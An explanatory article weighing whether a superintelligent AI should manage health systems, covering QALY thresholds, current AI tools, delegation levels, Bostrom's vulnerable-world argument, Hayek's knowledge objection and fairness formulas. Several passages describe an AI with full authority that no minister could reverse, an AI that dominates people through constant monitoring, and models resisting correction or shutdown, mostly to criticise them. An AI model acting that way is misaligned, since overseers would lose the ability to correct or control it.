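# Superintelligent AI as manager of national or global health systems

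## What running a health system involves and what an AI could take over

The proposal is that an AI far more capable than any human could run a national or global health system. It would divide scarce care among patients, forecast and contain outbreaks, and settle bioethical questions that now go to doctors, ministers and judges.

Such an AI would be a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. None exists. In *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics*, McKee, Rosenbacke and Stuckler (2024) use a common classification of AI into narrow, general and superintelligent. Narrow AI performs one task or a few closely related ones, such as recognising faces. General AI would reason and learn across many tasks, much as a person does. Superintelligence would surpass people in creativity, problem-solving and emotional intelligence,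 though they thought it questionable whether anyone could ever achieve it. They classed language models such as ChatGPT as narrow, which was easier to defend in October 2024 than it is now. By December 2026 the strongest models could prove new mathematical theorems, write most kinds of software and work through long tasks with little supervision. They still made mistakes on things that people find easy, and they did not outdo the best people in practically every field.

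### The jobs and who does them

Running a health system involves at least seven jobs, and no single body does all of them. England is a useful example because its system is unusually centralised. General taxation pays for the National Health Service (NHS), and a public body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), judges which new medicines are worth the NHS's money. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, is the nearest thing to a manager at the global level.

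| Job | Who does it in England | What the WHO does |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Parliament and the Treasury | Collects dues and donations for its own work |
| Choosing which treatments to fund | NICE, within limits that ministers set | Publishes a model list of essential medicines |
| Placing staff and supplies | NHS national and regional bodies, and hospitals | Advises, and sends supplies in emergencies |
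| Ranking patients | Doctors and nurses | Publishes guidance |
| Watching for outbreaks | The UK Health Security Agency | Gathers governments' reports and issues alerts |
| Using emergency powers | Ministers, under Acts of Parliament | Declares international emergencies and recommends measures |
| Ruling on ethical questions | Parliament, the courts, and clinicians with patients and families | Publishes guidance |

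Triage means ranking patients for treatment when staff cannot treat all of them at once. On an ordinary night, a nurse sends in the patient with chest pain before the one with a sprained ankle, and everyone is eventually seen. In a bad epidemic, with more patients than ventilators, triage can determine who gets treatment at all. The ethical questions arise at several levels. A doctor judges whether a confused patient is able to consent to surgery, a judge may rule when a family and a hospital disagree about ending life support, and Parliament decides whether assisted dying is lawful.

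The WHO mostly advises. It cannot close a border or order a lockdown, and the WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 gave it no power to do so. A global AI manager would need powers that governments have so far declined to give to anyone, so the global proposal is much more radical than the national one, in which an AI would take over powers that somebody already holds.

### How a cost-per-QALY threshold works

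Choosing treatments is the job that comes closest to a calculation already, so it is worth seeing how much of it really is one.

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health. Analysts give each state of health a weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, and multiply the weight by the years a patient spends in that state. A drug that raises a patient's health from a weight of 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years yields 10 × 0.2 = 2 QALYs. A drug that lets a patient live four years longer at a weight of 0.5 also yields 4 × 0.5 = 2 QALYs. By this measure, the two drugs do the same amount of good, even though only the second extends life.

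The next step is to divide the extra cost by the extra benefit:

cost per QALY gained = (cost of new treatment − cost of current treatment) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current treatment)

If the first drug costs £40,000 more per patient than the treatment it would replace, the extra cost is £20,000 per QALY gained. NICE compares this figure with a threshold because the budget is limited, and money spent on one drug can't be spent on other patients' care.

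NICE (2026) announced in April that its committees now use a threshold range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, after the government decided to raise the previous range of £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how committees apply the range, using the old figures, and the same rules carry over to the new ones. Below the range, a medicine should normally be recommended. Within it, the committee also weighs factors such as how uncertain the evidence is and how innovative the drug is. Above it, the medicine does not count as cost-effective. So the drug in the example passes at an extra cost of £40,000 (£20,000 per QALY), becomes a matter of judgement at £60,000 (£30,000 per QALY), and fails at £90,000 (£45,000 per QALY).

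For ultra-rare diseases the range is £100,000 to £300,000, and NICE also allows higher prices for some cures and for diseases that involve large health inequalities. It recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year, and expects the higher threshold to add three to five more.

In September 2026 NICE applied its threshold in draft guidance against lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection. According to Bone (2026), in *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use*, NICE accepted that the injection cuts the risk of HIV more than the preventive pills already in use, but judged it a poor use of NHS money. Collins (2026), in *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, identified the manufacturer's price as the obstacle and noted that generic companies have promised to sell the drug in low-income countries for $40 a year.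 A lower price or a higher threshold would have removed that obstacle, but a more exact estimate of the drug's benefits would not have.

The weights can matter as much as the threshold. During 2026 NICE replaced the questionnaire behind its quality-of-life scores, which had three levels of severity for each kind of problem, with a five-level version. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warned that the change could restrict access to some medicines, especially those that improve life without prolonging it. Lamb writes for the drug industry's trade body, which has an obvious interest, but the mechanism is sound, because changing the weight given to the same symptoms changes the number of QALYs a drug produces.

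An AI that forecasts better than people do could improve the estimates of survival, symptoms and cost. Part of the threshold is empirical too, since an analyst can try to estimate how much health the NHS loses elsewhere when it pays for a new drug. But paying up to ten times more per QALY for an ultra-rare disease is a choice about how much weight to give different patients' claims. The level of spending is also a political choice, and regulations that came into force on 24 March 2026 give ministers a limited power to set the standard threshold themselves (UK government, 2026). Ministers would keep that power if an AI only did NICE's arithmetic, but an AI that set the threshold would be deciding what the country spends on medicines.

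### Tasks that AI can already help with

Public health specialists mostly discuss using AI for forecasting and logistics. Outbreak warning is the oldest of these uses. On 30 December 2019, ProMED, an email network started in 1994 and still run by human editors, picked up posts on the Chinese site Weibo about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. McKee and colleagues think sifting such signals is an obvious job for AI, because there are now far more of them than people can read. Adding data on weather, travel and living conditions also makes it possible to estimate where an outbreak is likely before anyone falls ill.

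A second use is managing supplies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers working with a large retail chain used online orders, searches and social media posts to detect panic buying, and changed how the chain distributed goods such as toilet paper and canned soup. Another team built a model for planning what to send and which routes vehicles should take after a disaster, and checked it against data from the 2017 Kermanshah earthquake in Iran. Matching many patients at once to oxygen, isolation rooms and monitoring is harder, and McKee and colleagues could cite only a proof of concept in virtual simulations.

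They also list failures. Many COVID-19 models drew on data from one setting, such as hospital admissions, and their makers should not have applied them more widely. Many datasets did not record ethnicity, so nobody could check whether a model worked equally well across ethnic groups. Some care-home robots meant to lift residents gave the staff more work. A superintelligence might be much better at noticing gaps in the data, but it would still have to collect any facts that no one had recorded.

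Think Global Health described a closed meeting of doctors, epidemiologists, AI engineers and economists at the World Health Assembly, the WHO's yearly gathering of governments. They wanted AI to provide information that officials had lacked during COVID-19 about how people were behaving and moving about, and about the burden a measure such as closing schools would place on a particular community. They were enthusiastic and called on governments to stop patching broken systems, but they described AI as support for local experts and did not propose replacing them.

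### Advice, bounded decision and full authority

The same software can have very different amounts of power depending on how its output is used, so it helps to distinguish three degrees of delegation.

When an AI advises, it makes recommendations and a person decides. For example, hospitals can use models to identify patients who are likely to have a long stay or who show early signs of getting worse. A nurse or doctor then decides whether to act.

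With a bounded decision, the AI decides within limits that people set and can reverse. The clearest example is in Utah, the first US state to let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). State and federal law do not technically allow this, but Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to step in, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system, Doctronic, is a chatbot that patients use online instead of visiting a doctor's office. The state plans to reduce human oversight in phases if the results stay good enough.

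Early results look favourable but limited. In *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, Yeşil (2026) reported that doctors who reviewed the system's recommendations agreed with 91% of them at first and 97% after a second review. Yeşil cautions that this agreement measures whether the AI followed the protocol, not whether patients came to harm months later because a routine renewal had replaced a conversation with a doctor.

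The limits on the AI are real, but the doctors who object most do not control them. Utah's medical board wanted the pilot halted, but the state went on to add three more, for first prescriptions of acne treatment, refills, and care plans in pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

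An AI with full authority would set the health system's goals and make decisions that no minister or court could reverse in practice. No health system works this way. Such an AI might conclude that a country should spend less on the last months of life and more on childhood illness, and then move the money. It might also close schools in an epidemic on its own judgement.

Advice and decisions can be hard to separate in practice. McKee and colleagues warn of "false confirmations", in which an AI reinforces a wrong decision that a person was already inclined to make. If officials approve every recommendation because they lack the ability or time to check the reasoning, what the law calls advice has become closer to a decision.

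### How far leading health systems have gone

*Lessons from the world's leading AI-enabled health systems* (2026), published by the British charity The Health Foundation on 9 November, examines what the NHS can learn from organisations that use AI well. It grew out of an event with speakers from Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, the Mayo Clinic in the United States and Singapore's Ministry of Health, according to a piece of the same title by TRFT Library and Knowledge Service (2026). The Health Foundation's companion piece, *Three takeaways from our 2026 AI in the NHS Summit* (2026), reports that the policy debate has largely moved from whether to use AI to how best to deploy it and judge its performance. It adds that the benefits are unevenly spread and that good evidence on the tools is hard to produce.

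Samsung Medical Center is an example of a hospital at the front of the field, and it took decades to get there. In an interview for ICT&health's *From smart to intelligent* (2026), the hospital's technology chief, Jong-Soo Choi, traced the work back to 1994, when newspapers complained that patients waited three hours for three minutes with a doctor and then three more hours for their medicine. Doctors began typing prescriptions into computers that year. The hospital introduced digital X-rays in 1996 and got rid of its last paper outpatient records in 2008. It now manages its resources with a digital twin, a computer model that mirrors the hospital, according to *대형병원, AI 통합 플랫폼 경쟁…가상병원 가동·연동 규격 확정* (임, 2026), an article in a Korean technology newspaper. Other large Korean hospitals are also moving from single AI tools to platforms that connect operations, treatment and referrals.

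South Korea is also building a national network of AI agents that work inside patient records. It connects eight public hospital sites, with 35 planned by 2027 and all 72 public hospitals by 2029. *South Korea Links Regional Hospitals via AI Network* (Yesil, 2026) reported that preparing a patient's transfer used to take staff ten minutes and now takes ten seconds. Of these examples, the network comes closest to an AI that spans a country's hospitals, but it handles paperwork and does not decide which patients get beds or add any beds.

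Singapore's health minister wrote the foreword to the Centre for Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Health* (2026), which has chapters on responsible AI in practice and on leadership. In October, *CGH, SGH, NUH lauded as AI innovation leaders* (Lai, 2026) reported that three Singapore hospitals were among the leaders in a ranking for AI innovation. The ranking is based on reputation, digital maturity and accreditations, so it is weak evidence that patients at those hospitals do better. In England, the NHS announced a major rollout of AI tools in July to shorten waiting times, as part of a £10 billion programme (Aldane, 2026, *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*). In the United States, Medicare, the public insurer for older people, uses AI to help screen requests for certain treatments in a programme named WISeR.

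The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that every member country it interviewed used AI in its health system, but only 10% of AI applications for medical imaging were in use nationwide. Other uses have probably spread less, because imaging is one of the areas where medical AI is most developed.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has observed a superintelligence running anything, and no country has handed its health system to a less capable AI. There is little evidence even for today's tools. *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, a regularly updated brief from NSW Health, an Australian state health department, states that many of the most promising safeguards it lists are theoretical, or based on expert opinion, and have not been tested in a real health system.

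The existing evidence includes written arguments and scenarios, mathematical results about fairness, outbreak forecasts that researchers scored against what happened, and simulations of containment policy. Evidence closer to practice includes field trials in national programmes, audits of algorithms that already ration care, experiments on how AI models answer ethical dilemmas, public surveys, and the political history of concentrated power. Most of the tests involve systems that, unlike a superintelligence with full authority, are narrow and can be switched off.

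## Arguments and scenarios for giving the task to a superintelligence

The people who write most about superintelligence expect it to improve medicine greatly, but hardly any propose giving it full authority over a health system. Arguments for doing so are scattered across essays by the heads of AI companies, philosophers' work on catastrophic risk, and one set of scenarios about public health. The main objection is a roughly century-old argument from economics.

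### What the heads of AI companies propose

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. Among the ways AI could help poor countries, he is perhaps most optimistic about distributing health interventions. Centrally run campaigns have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio and guinea worm. These campaigns rely partly on mathematical models of how disease spreads, and he thinks a smarter-than-human AI could do that modelling better. New inventions could also simplify the logistics. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it, whereas a one-dose vaccine would take a single visit. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five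 to ten years.

Amodei is less confident about economics. He doubts that an AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, that is, work out what an economy should produce without market prices. He also thinks governments should not hand their economic policy to an AI even if it could. Managing a health system involves both logistics and economic policy. Planning vaccine deliveries is logistics, but deciding how much to spend on vaccines and how much on schools is economic policy. His views therefore support letting an AI plan the deliveries but count against letting it set the budget. He adds that any plan has to deal with corruption and with people who distrust effective treatments. Better delivery routes would not stop officials from selling donated medicines, for example.

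Microsoft's proposal is narrower. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman, the head of its AI division, argued against building a system with unlimited scope and a high degree of autonomy. He prefers several superintelligences, each for a field such as medicine or energy, because he thinks narrower systems are easier to control. He expected the medical one within a few years and said it would diagnose the full range of diseases at expert level and help with planning and prediction in working clinics. As evidence, he cites a Microsoft system that solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles published in a leading medical journal, and says doctors solve about 20% at most. That result is impressive, but the puzzles test skill at diagnosing one patient from a written case, not at making decisions for a health system, such as how many scanners a region should buy. The projects described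 in Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*, including a model built with the Mayo Clinic, also aim to help patients and clinicians with individual care.

An AI that managed a whole health system could not stay within medicine in Suleyman's sense, because managing an epidemic also involves judgments about schools, borders and sick pay. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Suleyman would accept a less capable system to keep people in charge.

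In September 2026 Microsoft put this position into a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft should guide models from 2027. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the models would never resist correction or shutdown, would communicate in ways people can understand, and would treat any breach of the code as a failure. Under such a code, an AI might be allowed to close a hospital ward, but it would have to reopen the ward if a minister told it to. The AI could give advice and make bounded decisions, but it could not have full authority. A written rule does not guarantee that a trained model will follow it. Suleyman himself wrote that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could guarantee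 the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than them.

### Arguments from catastrophe

Philosophers have also asked what governments should want if superintelligence arrives. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) assume that it will, and try to derive policy aims that people with very different politics could share. In what they call a "vector field" approach, they look for a simple rule that converts the weight a person now gives to an aim, such as economic equality, into the weight the same person should give it in the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. If the rule adds the same amount of weight to the aim for everyone, a socialist and a libertarian should both give it more weight than they do now, though they will still disagree about how much it should have.

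Several of the aims they derive concern health. Because superintelligence might greatly extend life, it matters more than usual that progress comes soon enough for people alive today to benefit. It might also destroy humanity, so safety work deserves more effort than usual. These aims conflict, and a healthy 30-year-old can wait longer for a safer system than a 75-year-old can. The method identifies which considerations become more important but leaves the trade-off to whoever is choosing.

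Bostrom and colleagues also want better ways to prevent failures of global coordination, such as a race in which AI developers neglect safety to finish first. One option they mention is to prefer a path that gives some actor enough of an advantage to stabilise the world if necessary. This is the closest they come to endorsing central control, and the actor need not be an AI.

The strongest argument for a powerful global health monitor comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nuclear bombs turned out to be difficult to make,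 but biological weapons might not be, and another of his examples is do-it-yourself biotechnology that lets people with basic training kill millions.

His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
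- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. The WHO estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population.

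Bostrom thinks ordinary policing would not be enough to stop people from using catastrophically dangerous inventions. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people could make a pathogen that would cause a catastrophe, and each year one in a million of them tries, so there is one attempt a year on average. If police stopped 99% of attempts, the risk of catastrophe would be about 1% a year, or about 63% over a century. Bostrom concludes that a general defence against such inventions would need real-time surveillance everywhere in the world, and that in some cases it would have to be in place before the technology exists. Only a machine could watch that much data, so it is natural to imagine an AI in the role, although the argument for surveillance does not cover who should run the system or what else they should control.

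Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance. The numbers above depend entirely on the guess that one person in a million would try. If only one in a billion would, the same police would leave a risk of about 0.1% over a century.

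Bostrom also suggests cheaper partial defences, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines. A government could adopt all of these without an AI manager. They would not protect against every black ball, but they target engineered pathogens, the danger most relevant to health. They also do not require worldwide surveillance, which would be very useful to anyone trying to seize power.

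### Four scenarios for public health

Koebe, Schillings and Schwarz (2023) come closest to describing what a superintelligence might do to the health of a whole population. They used a business planning method, developed at the oil company Shell, in which planners choose two important uncertainties and describe a future for each combination of outcomes. They chose whether the AI dominates people and whether health gets better or worse. A panel of experts checked the stories for contradictions. The table gives a present-day analogy for each story in brackets.

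| | Health improves | Health worsens |
|---|---|---|
| The AI dominates | Constant monitoring steers people towards healthy lives (China's social credit system) | An AI maximises a company's profit and accepts the damage to health (Facebook) |
| People dominate | People use AI to improve their own health and make their own choices (Silicon Valley's hopes for a technological singularity) | States and groups use AI to manipulate opinion (disinformation about COVID-19 vaccines) |

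The scenario in which a dominant AI improves health is closest to the proposal that AI should run the health system. In it, the AI reads every new study, watches how people live and nudges them towards healthier behaviour, and unhealthy habits eventually disappear. People live longer, miss less work and cost the state less in medical care. Koebe and colleagues expect poorer people to gain most, because unhealthy lifestyles affect them most. But everyone loses privacy and some control over their own life.

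Whether this trade-off is a good one depends on which decisions count as mistakes. Koebe and colleagues write of the AI eliminating "irrational decisions" that damage health. That description fits some decisions, such as those of a smoker who has tried to quit five times and would welcome help. But a mountaineer may understand the risks and still want to climb, and a dying patient may refuse another round of chemotherapy to spend a month at home. An AI that considered only health would treat all these choices as errors to correct. Koebe and colleagues label the scenario positive because health improves in it, and they state that the label is not a moral judgement.

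Their safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the scenario. They want transparency towards public authorities, independent monitoring and a division of power, which make sense for an AI that people can overrule. If the AI dominates, somebody has to explain how the monitors would make it obey. The scenario also requires the public to accept comprehensive surveillance. They mention that policymakers could build on surveillance introduced against outside threats such as terrorism, but accepting cameras to catch terrorists does not imply consent to an AI monitoring what people eat.

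Scenario analysis can reveal a risk that planners had overlooked or a conflict between two goals, but it cannot show how likely any of the futures is. Koebe and colleagues assumed better health in this scenario by choosing it as one end of an axis, so the scenario is not evidence that a dominant AI would improve health. The analogies don't provide that evidence either. China's social credit system is a patchwork of official schemes with no single national score for every citizen, and nobody designed it to improve health. Different axes would also have produced different futures. If the second axis had been whether people could still vote the AI out, the healthy but closely monitored society would have split into two very different ones. Koebe and colleagues acknowledge that their work is speculative and involved no new data collection, and that no scenario will happen in its pure form.

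They also propose that governments agree through the WHO on universal laws for algorithms, modelled on the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, with the protection of human life as the highest principle. Such a law would forbid an AI to kill patients to save money, but it would not help the AI choose between two patients who will both die without the last ventilator. If taken literally, it would also favour the heavily monitored society, since restrictions such as a ban on mountaineering protect human life.

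### Five reasons to delegate

None of these writers sets out a complete argument for putting a superintelligence in charge, but their work suggests one:

1. A superintelligence would have more information about people's health than any ministry has.
2. It would make better plans from that information.
3. It would act faster than committees and parliaments.
4. It could coordinate hospitals, regions and countries that now work against one another.
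5. It would have no career, party or shareholders to protect.
6. Therefore it would run a health system better than people do, and people should give it the authority.

Where records already exist, a superintelligence would plausibly have more information to work with, because it could read every patient's file in a country, which no official can do. But people change what they disclose when they know how someone will use it. If admitting to heavy drinking moves a patient down the list for a liver transplant, fewer patients will admit to it. A superintelligence that rations care may therefore get worse information than a doctor who only treats patients, unless it monitors people so closely that it no longer needs their answers.

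Better planning helps most when poor planning is the bottleneck. Amodei describes this in terms of the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much being smarter helps with a given task. If a hospital has 30 patients who need ventilators and only 20 ventilators, an AI might save lives by finding ten spare ones at a hospital an hour away. If no nearby hospital has any to spare, the AI can only choose who goes without. Sierra Leone has already tried using AI to work out where essential medicines should go.

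Speed matters a great deal in epidemics. If cases double every three days, a committee that takes nine days to agree will face eight times as many cases as when it started. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. But governments can get most of the benefit by authorising certain actions in advance. Parliament could let an AI send out tests immediately, or close an airport for 48 hours, with the closure lapsing unless ministers renewed it. Speed also makes errors more dangerous, since a wrong order could reach every hospital in a country before anyone noticed.

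Poor coordination between countries is a weakness of the present system. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries quickly banned flights from southern Africa. Such bans give the next government that finds a dangerous variant a reason not to report it. A global manager that could forbid the bans, or compensate the country that reported, would remove that reason. But a government that refuses to be bound by the WHO may be just as unwilling to be bound by an AI. An AI could make agreement easier if each side believed its calculations were impartial, but that belief would be hard to sustain if one country or company had built it.

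A superintelligence would not need to win an election or please a future employer, but the people who chose its goals might still be acting in their own interest. In the profit scenario of Koebe and colleagues, the AI has no greed of its own and does what the company wants. Training might also give it aims that nobody intended. Officials' self-interest can also be useful, because a minister who closes a popular hospital can lose her seat and so has a reason to listen to the people who use it. An AI could not lose a seat, so it would need some other reason to listen to them.

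Even if the first five claims were all true, the sixth would need a further premise about what "better" means and who gets to decide. Most of the benefits don't require full authority. An AI that only gave advice could still provide better information and plans, and one that made decisions within set limits could still act faster. Coordination is a stronger reason to grant authority that governments cannot easily take back, because a country that was free to leave might do so as soon as the AI sent vaccines elsewhere. Freedom from self-interest also seems to favour such authority, since self-interested officials could otherwise overrule the AI. The claims about coordination and self-interest are also the ones that depend most on who builds the system.

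### The knowledge objection

The most developed objection to central planning began with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not calculate rationally. Suppose a planner can build a hospital with more steel and less labour, or the reverse. To know which design is cheaper, she needs to compare a tonne of steel with a week of a bricklayer's time. Market prices make the comparison possible because they reflect what other people would give up to have the steel or the bricklayer's time. If the state owns all the steelworks and building firms, nobody buys or sells these things in a real market, so there are no such prices, and the planner might know every technical fact about construction without knowing which design wastes less.

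In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could imitate a market. They would announce a price for steel, raise it if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up. With enough adjustments they would arrive at the right prices without private owners.

Friedrich Hayek, who had studied with Mises, thought this reply missed the main difficulty. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) and later work, he argued that the facts a planner needs are not already there for her to collect. The problem has three parts.

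The knowledge needed to run a health system is spread across many people. A warehouse manager knows that one freezer is unreliable, and a village nurse knows that the road floods in March. Each fact matters for delivering vaccines, but there are millions like them and they change every day. In Hayek's own example of dispersed knowledge, a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users everywhere economise without needing to know about the mine.

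Much knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully state it. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is about to get worse before any measurements change, but she might be able to write down only part of how she knows.

Some of the knowledge does not exist until people make choices. A patient may not know how much pain she would accept for six more months of life until she faces the decision. A clinic finds a way to do cataract operations at half the cost by trying new methods, often after several have failed. Hayek called competition a discovery procedure for this reason. A larger computer would not help to obtain this knowledge, because the data do not exist yet.

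Modern computing has partly answered the objection. In the 1960s Lange suggested that a computer could solve the planner's equations directly, and in 1993 Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued that computers of the time could plan a whole economy, partly because most products use only a small fraction of all possible inputs. Their argument addresses the amount of arithmetic but not how the planner would get accurate numbers, and people have reasons to report false ones. For example, a hospital that expects rationing may ask for twice as many ventilators as it needs.

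Sensors and electronic records make dispersed knowledge easier to collect. In a note to his essay, Amodei cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's point that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. This is good evidence that central planning can work on a very large scale, but it does not show that planning would work without a market, because Walmart can see competitors' prices and lose customers who dislike its choices.

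Machine learning is the best reply to the argument from tacit knowledge. A model can learn to detect tumours from thousands of labelled scans without any radiologist explaining how to see them. Machines now routinely use knowledge nobody could put into words, a possibility Hayek could reasonably have doubted in 1945. But they still need examples, so if a nurse's judgement depends on a patient's smell or tone of voice and nobody records either, a model can't learn to make that judgement.

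A planner has the most difficulty obtaining knowledge that people create by making choices. A superintelligence might predict many choices very well, and it could run trials to discover the rest. But a trial of a new way to organise clinics takes months, and the AI can learn what people prefer only if they are free to behave differently. The economy would also be harder to predict if hospitals, drug companies and patients had powerful AIs of their own, because the planner would have to anticipate agents that might be as clever as it is.

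A manager can sometimes use local knowledge without collecting it. Feeding America, a network of US food banks, used to assign donated food centrally. Since 2005 its food banks have bid for food with an artificial currency, and those that serve more poor people receive more currency. A food bank with plenty of potatoes can save its currency for cereal, and headquarters doesn't need to know about the potatoes. An AI could divide supplies among hospitals in a similar way. The AI would design the rules, and the hospitals would still make many of the decisions.

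Health care is also an unusual case for an argument about prices, because much of it already lacks them. NHS patients pay nothing for most hospital care, and insured patients elsewhere often pay only a small part of the bill. Nearly every country bans the sale of organs. An unconscious patient cannot compare emergency departments, and the price of a vaccine does not include its benefit to people whom the vaccinated person would otherwise have infected. In these areas an AI would replace waiting lists, fixed fees and professional judgement, and it might well do better.

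Prices still matter for what health systems buy, because nurses' wages and the costs of scanners, electricity and many medicines carry information from outside markets. An AI running one country's health service could keep using these prices, but a global AI that owned the drug factories and set every health worker's pay would lose many of them and face the problem Mises described. The calculation objection is therefore much stronger against a single manager of all the world's health care than against an AI that takes over the NHS. Both would have difficulty with the tacit and local knowledge of staff.

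### Superintelligence as a bid for power

Some critics think the premise of this discussion is wrong. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued that predictions of superintelligence are a strategy for gaining power. He argued that companies warn that a godlike machine is coming, present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it, and ask for money and light regulation to do so. Meanwhile, in his view, attention moves away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased algorithms and close surveillance of warehouse workers.

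A health minister who expects a superintelligence to fix the hospitals in five years may put off training nurses, or give a company access to patients' records on generous terms. If the superintelligence arrives late, the country will lack the nurses it would have trained, and the company will still have the records.

The commercial motive is real, but it does not make the predictions false. O'Sullivan wrote that forecasts of human-level AI had been slipping for decades, but that record has become a weaker reason for doubt as AI has improved during 2026. His account also fits Amodei's and Suleyman's proposals less well than some others. Both men run organisations that would profit from medical AI, but neither asks for authority over a health system, and both argue for limits on what governments should hand over. Under their proposals, however, companies like theirs would still build the systems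 that health services would come to depend on.

O'Sullivan wants the public to make these choices. He suggests public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources, proof of safety before deployment, and citizens' assemblies with real authority over contentious uses of AI. He argues that people can decide whether they want the police to use a model without understanding how it learns. The same is true of patients deciding whether an AI should control their waiting list.

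## What mathematics and ethics show about specifying fairness

An AI that controlled a waiting list would need a rule for ranking the people on it. Software that searches for the best plan compares plans by a score, which someone has to define before the search begins. An instruction to "be fair" isn't enough, because people use "fair" to describe rules that conflict.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) treats allocation, or deciding who receives a scarce resource, as a problem of this kind. The AI assigns the available beds and scans to maximise total expected benefit, meaning the difference they make to patients. A patient who will probably die with or without a monitored bed is at high risk but gains little from it. Ferzana simulated 500 emergency patients competing for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. Ranking patients by expected benefit produced 18–25% more benefit than ranking them by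 risk, although the predictions were equally accurate. Ranking by benefit was expected to win, because Ferzana scored both policies by the quantity it was built to maximise. The simulation still illustrates how much can depend on the score used to rank patients when the predictions stay the same.

### Four rules and one drug

Suppose a hospital has 100 courses of a drug and 200 patients who need one. The 100 patients in group A will each have 50 QALYs over their whole lives without the drug and 60 with it. The 100 patients in group B will each have 30 without it and 38 with it. Four well-known rules give different answers:

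- Total-benefit maximisation gives every course to group A, because that yields 1,000 QALYs and treating group B yields only 800.
- Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off the person who receives it. It may favour group B, depending on how much more the benefit counts.
- Maximin helps the worst off first. Group B gets everything, and would do so even if the drug gave each of its patients only one extra week.
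- An equal-chance lottery gives each of the 200 patients a 50% chance. On average 50 courses go to each group, which yields 900 QALYs.

A welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's outcomes into one score, so that policies can be ranked. A common one comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson's work on income inequality:

W = sum of u^(1 − e) / (1 − e)

Here u is a person's lifetime QALYs, the sum runs over all patients, and e sets the weight on the worse off. At e = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so each patient's term becomes the natural logarithm of u. When e is 0, W is the total number of QALYs. As e rises, an extra QALY adds less to W if it goes to someone who already has many. For very large e, the formula ranks policies much as maximin does.

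| e | Rise in W if group A gets the drug | Rise in W if group B gets the drug | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | A |
| 0.5 | 135.0 | 137.4 | B |
| 1 | 18.2 | 23.6 | B |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.70 | B |

The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row. The choice changes near e = 0.46, so someone who favors e = 0.4 and someone who favors e = 0.5 will treat different people, even if they agree on every medical fact. A superintelligence might discover that each person in group B would gain 11 QALYs, and then both would choose B. But greater intelligence alone would not give the AI a value for e.

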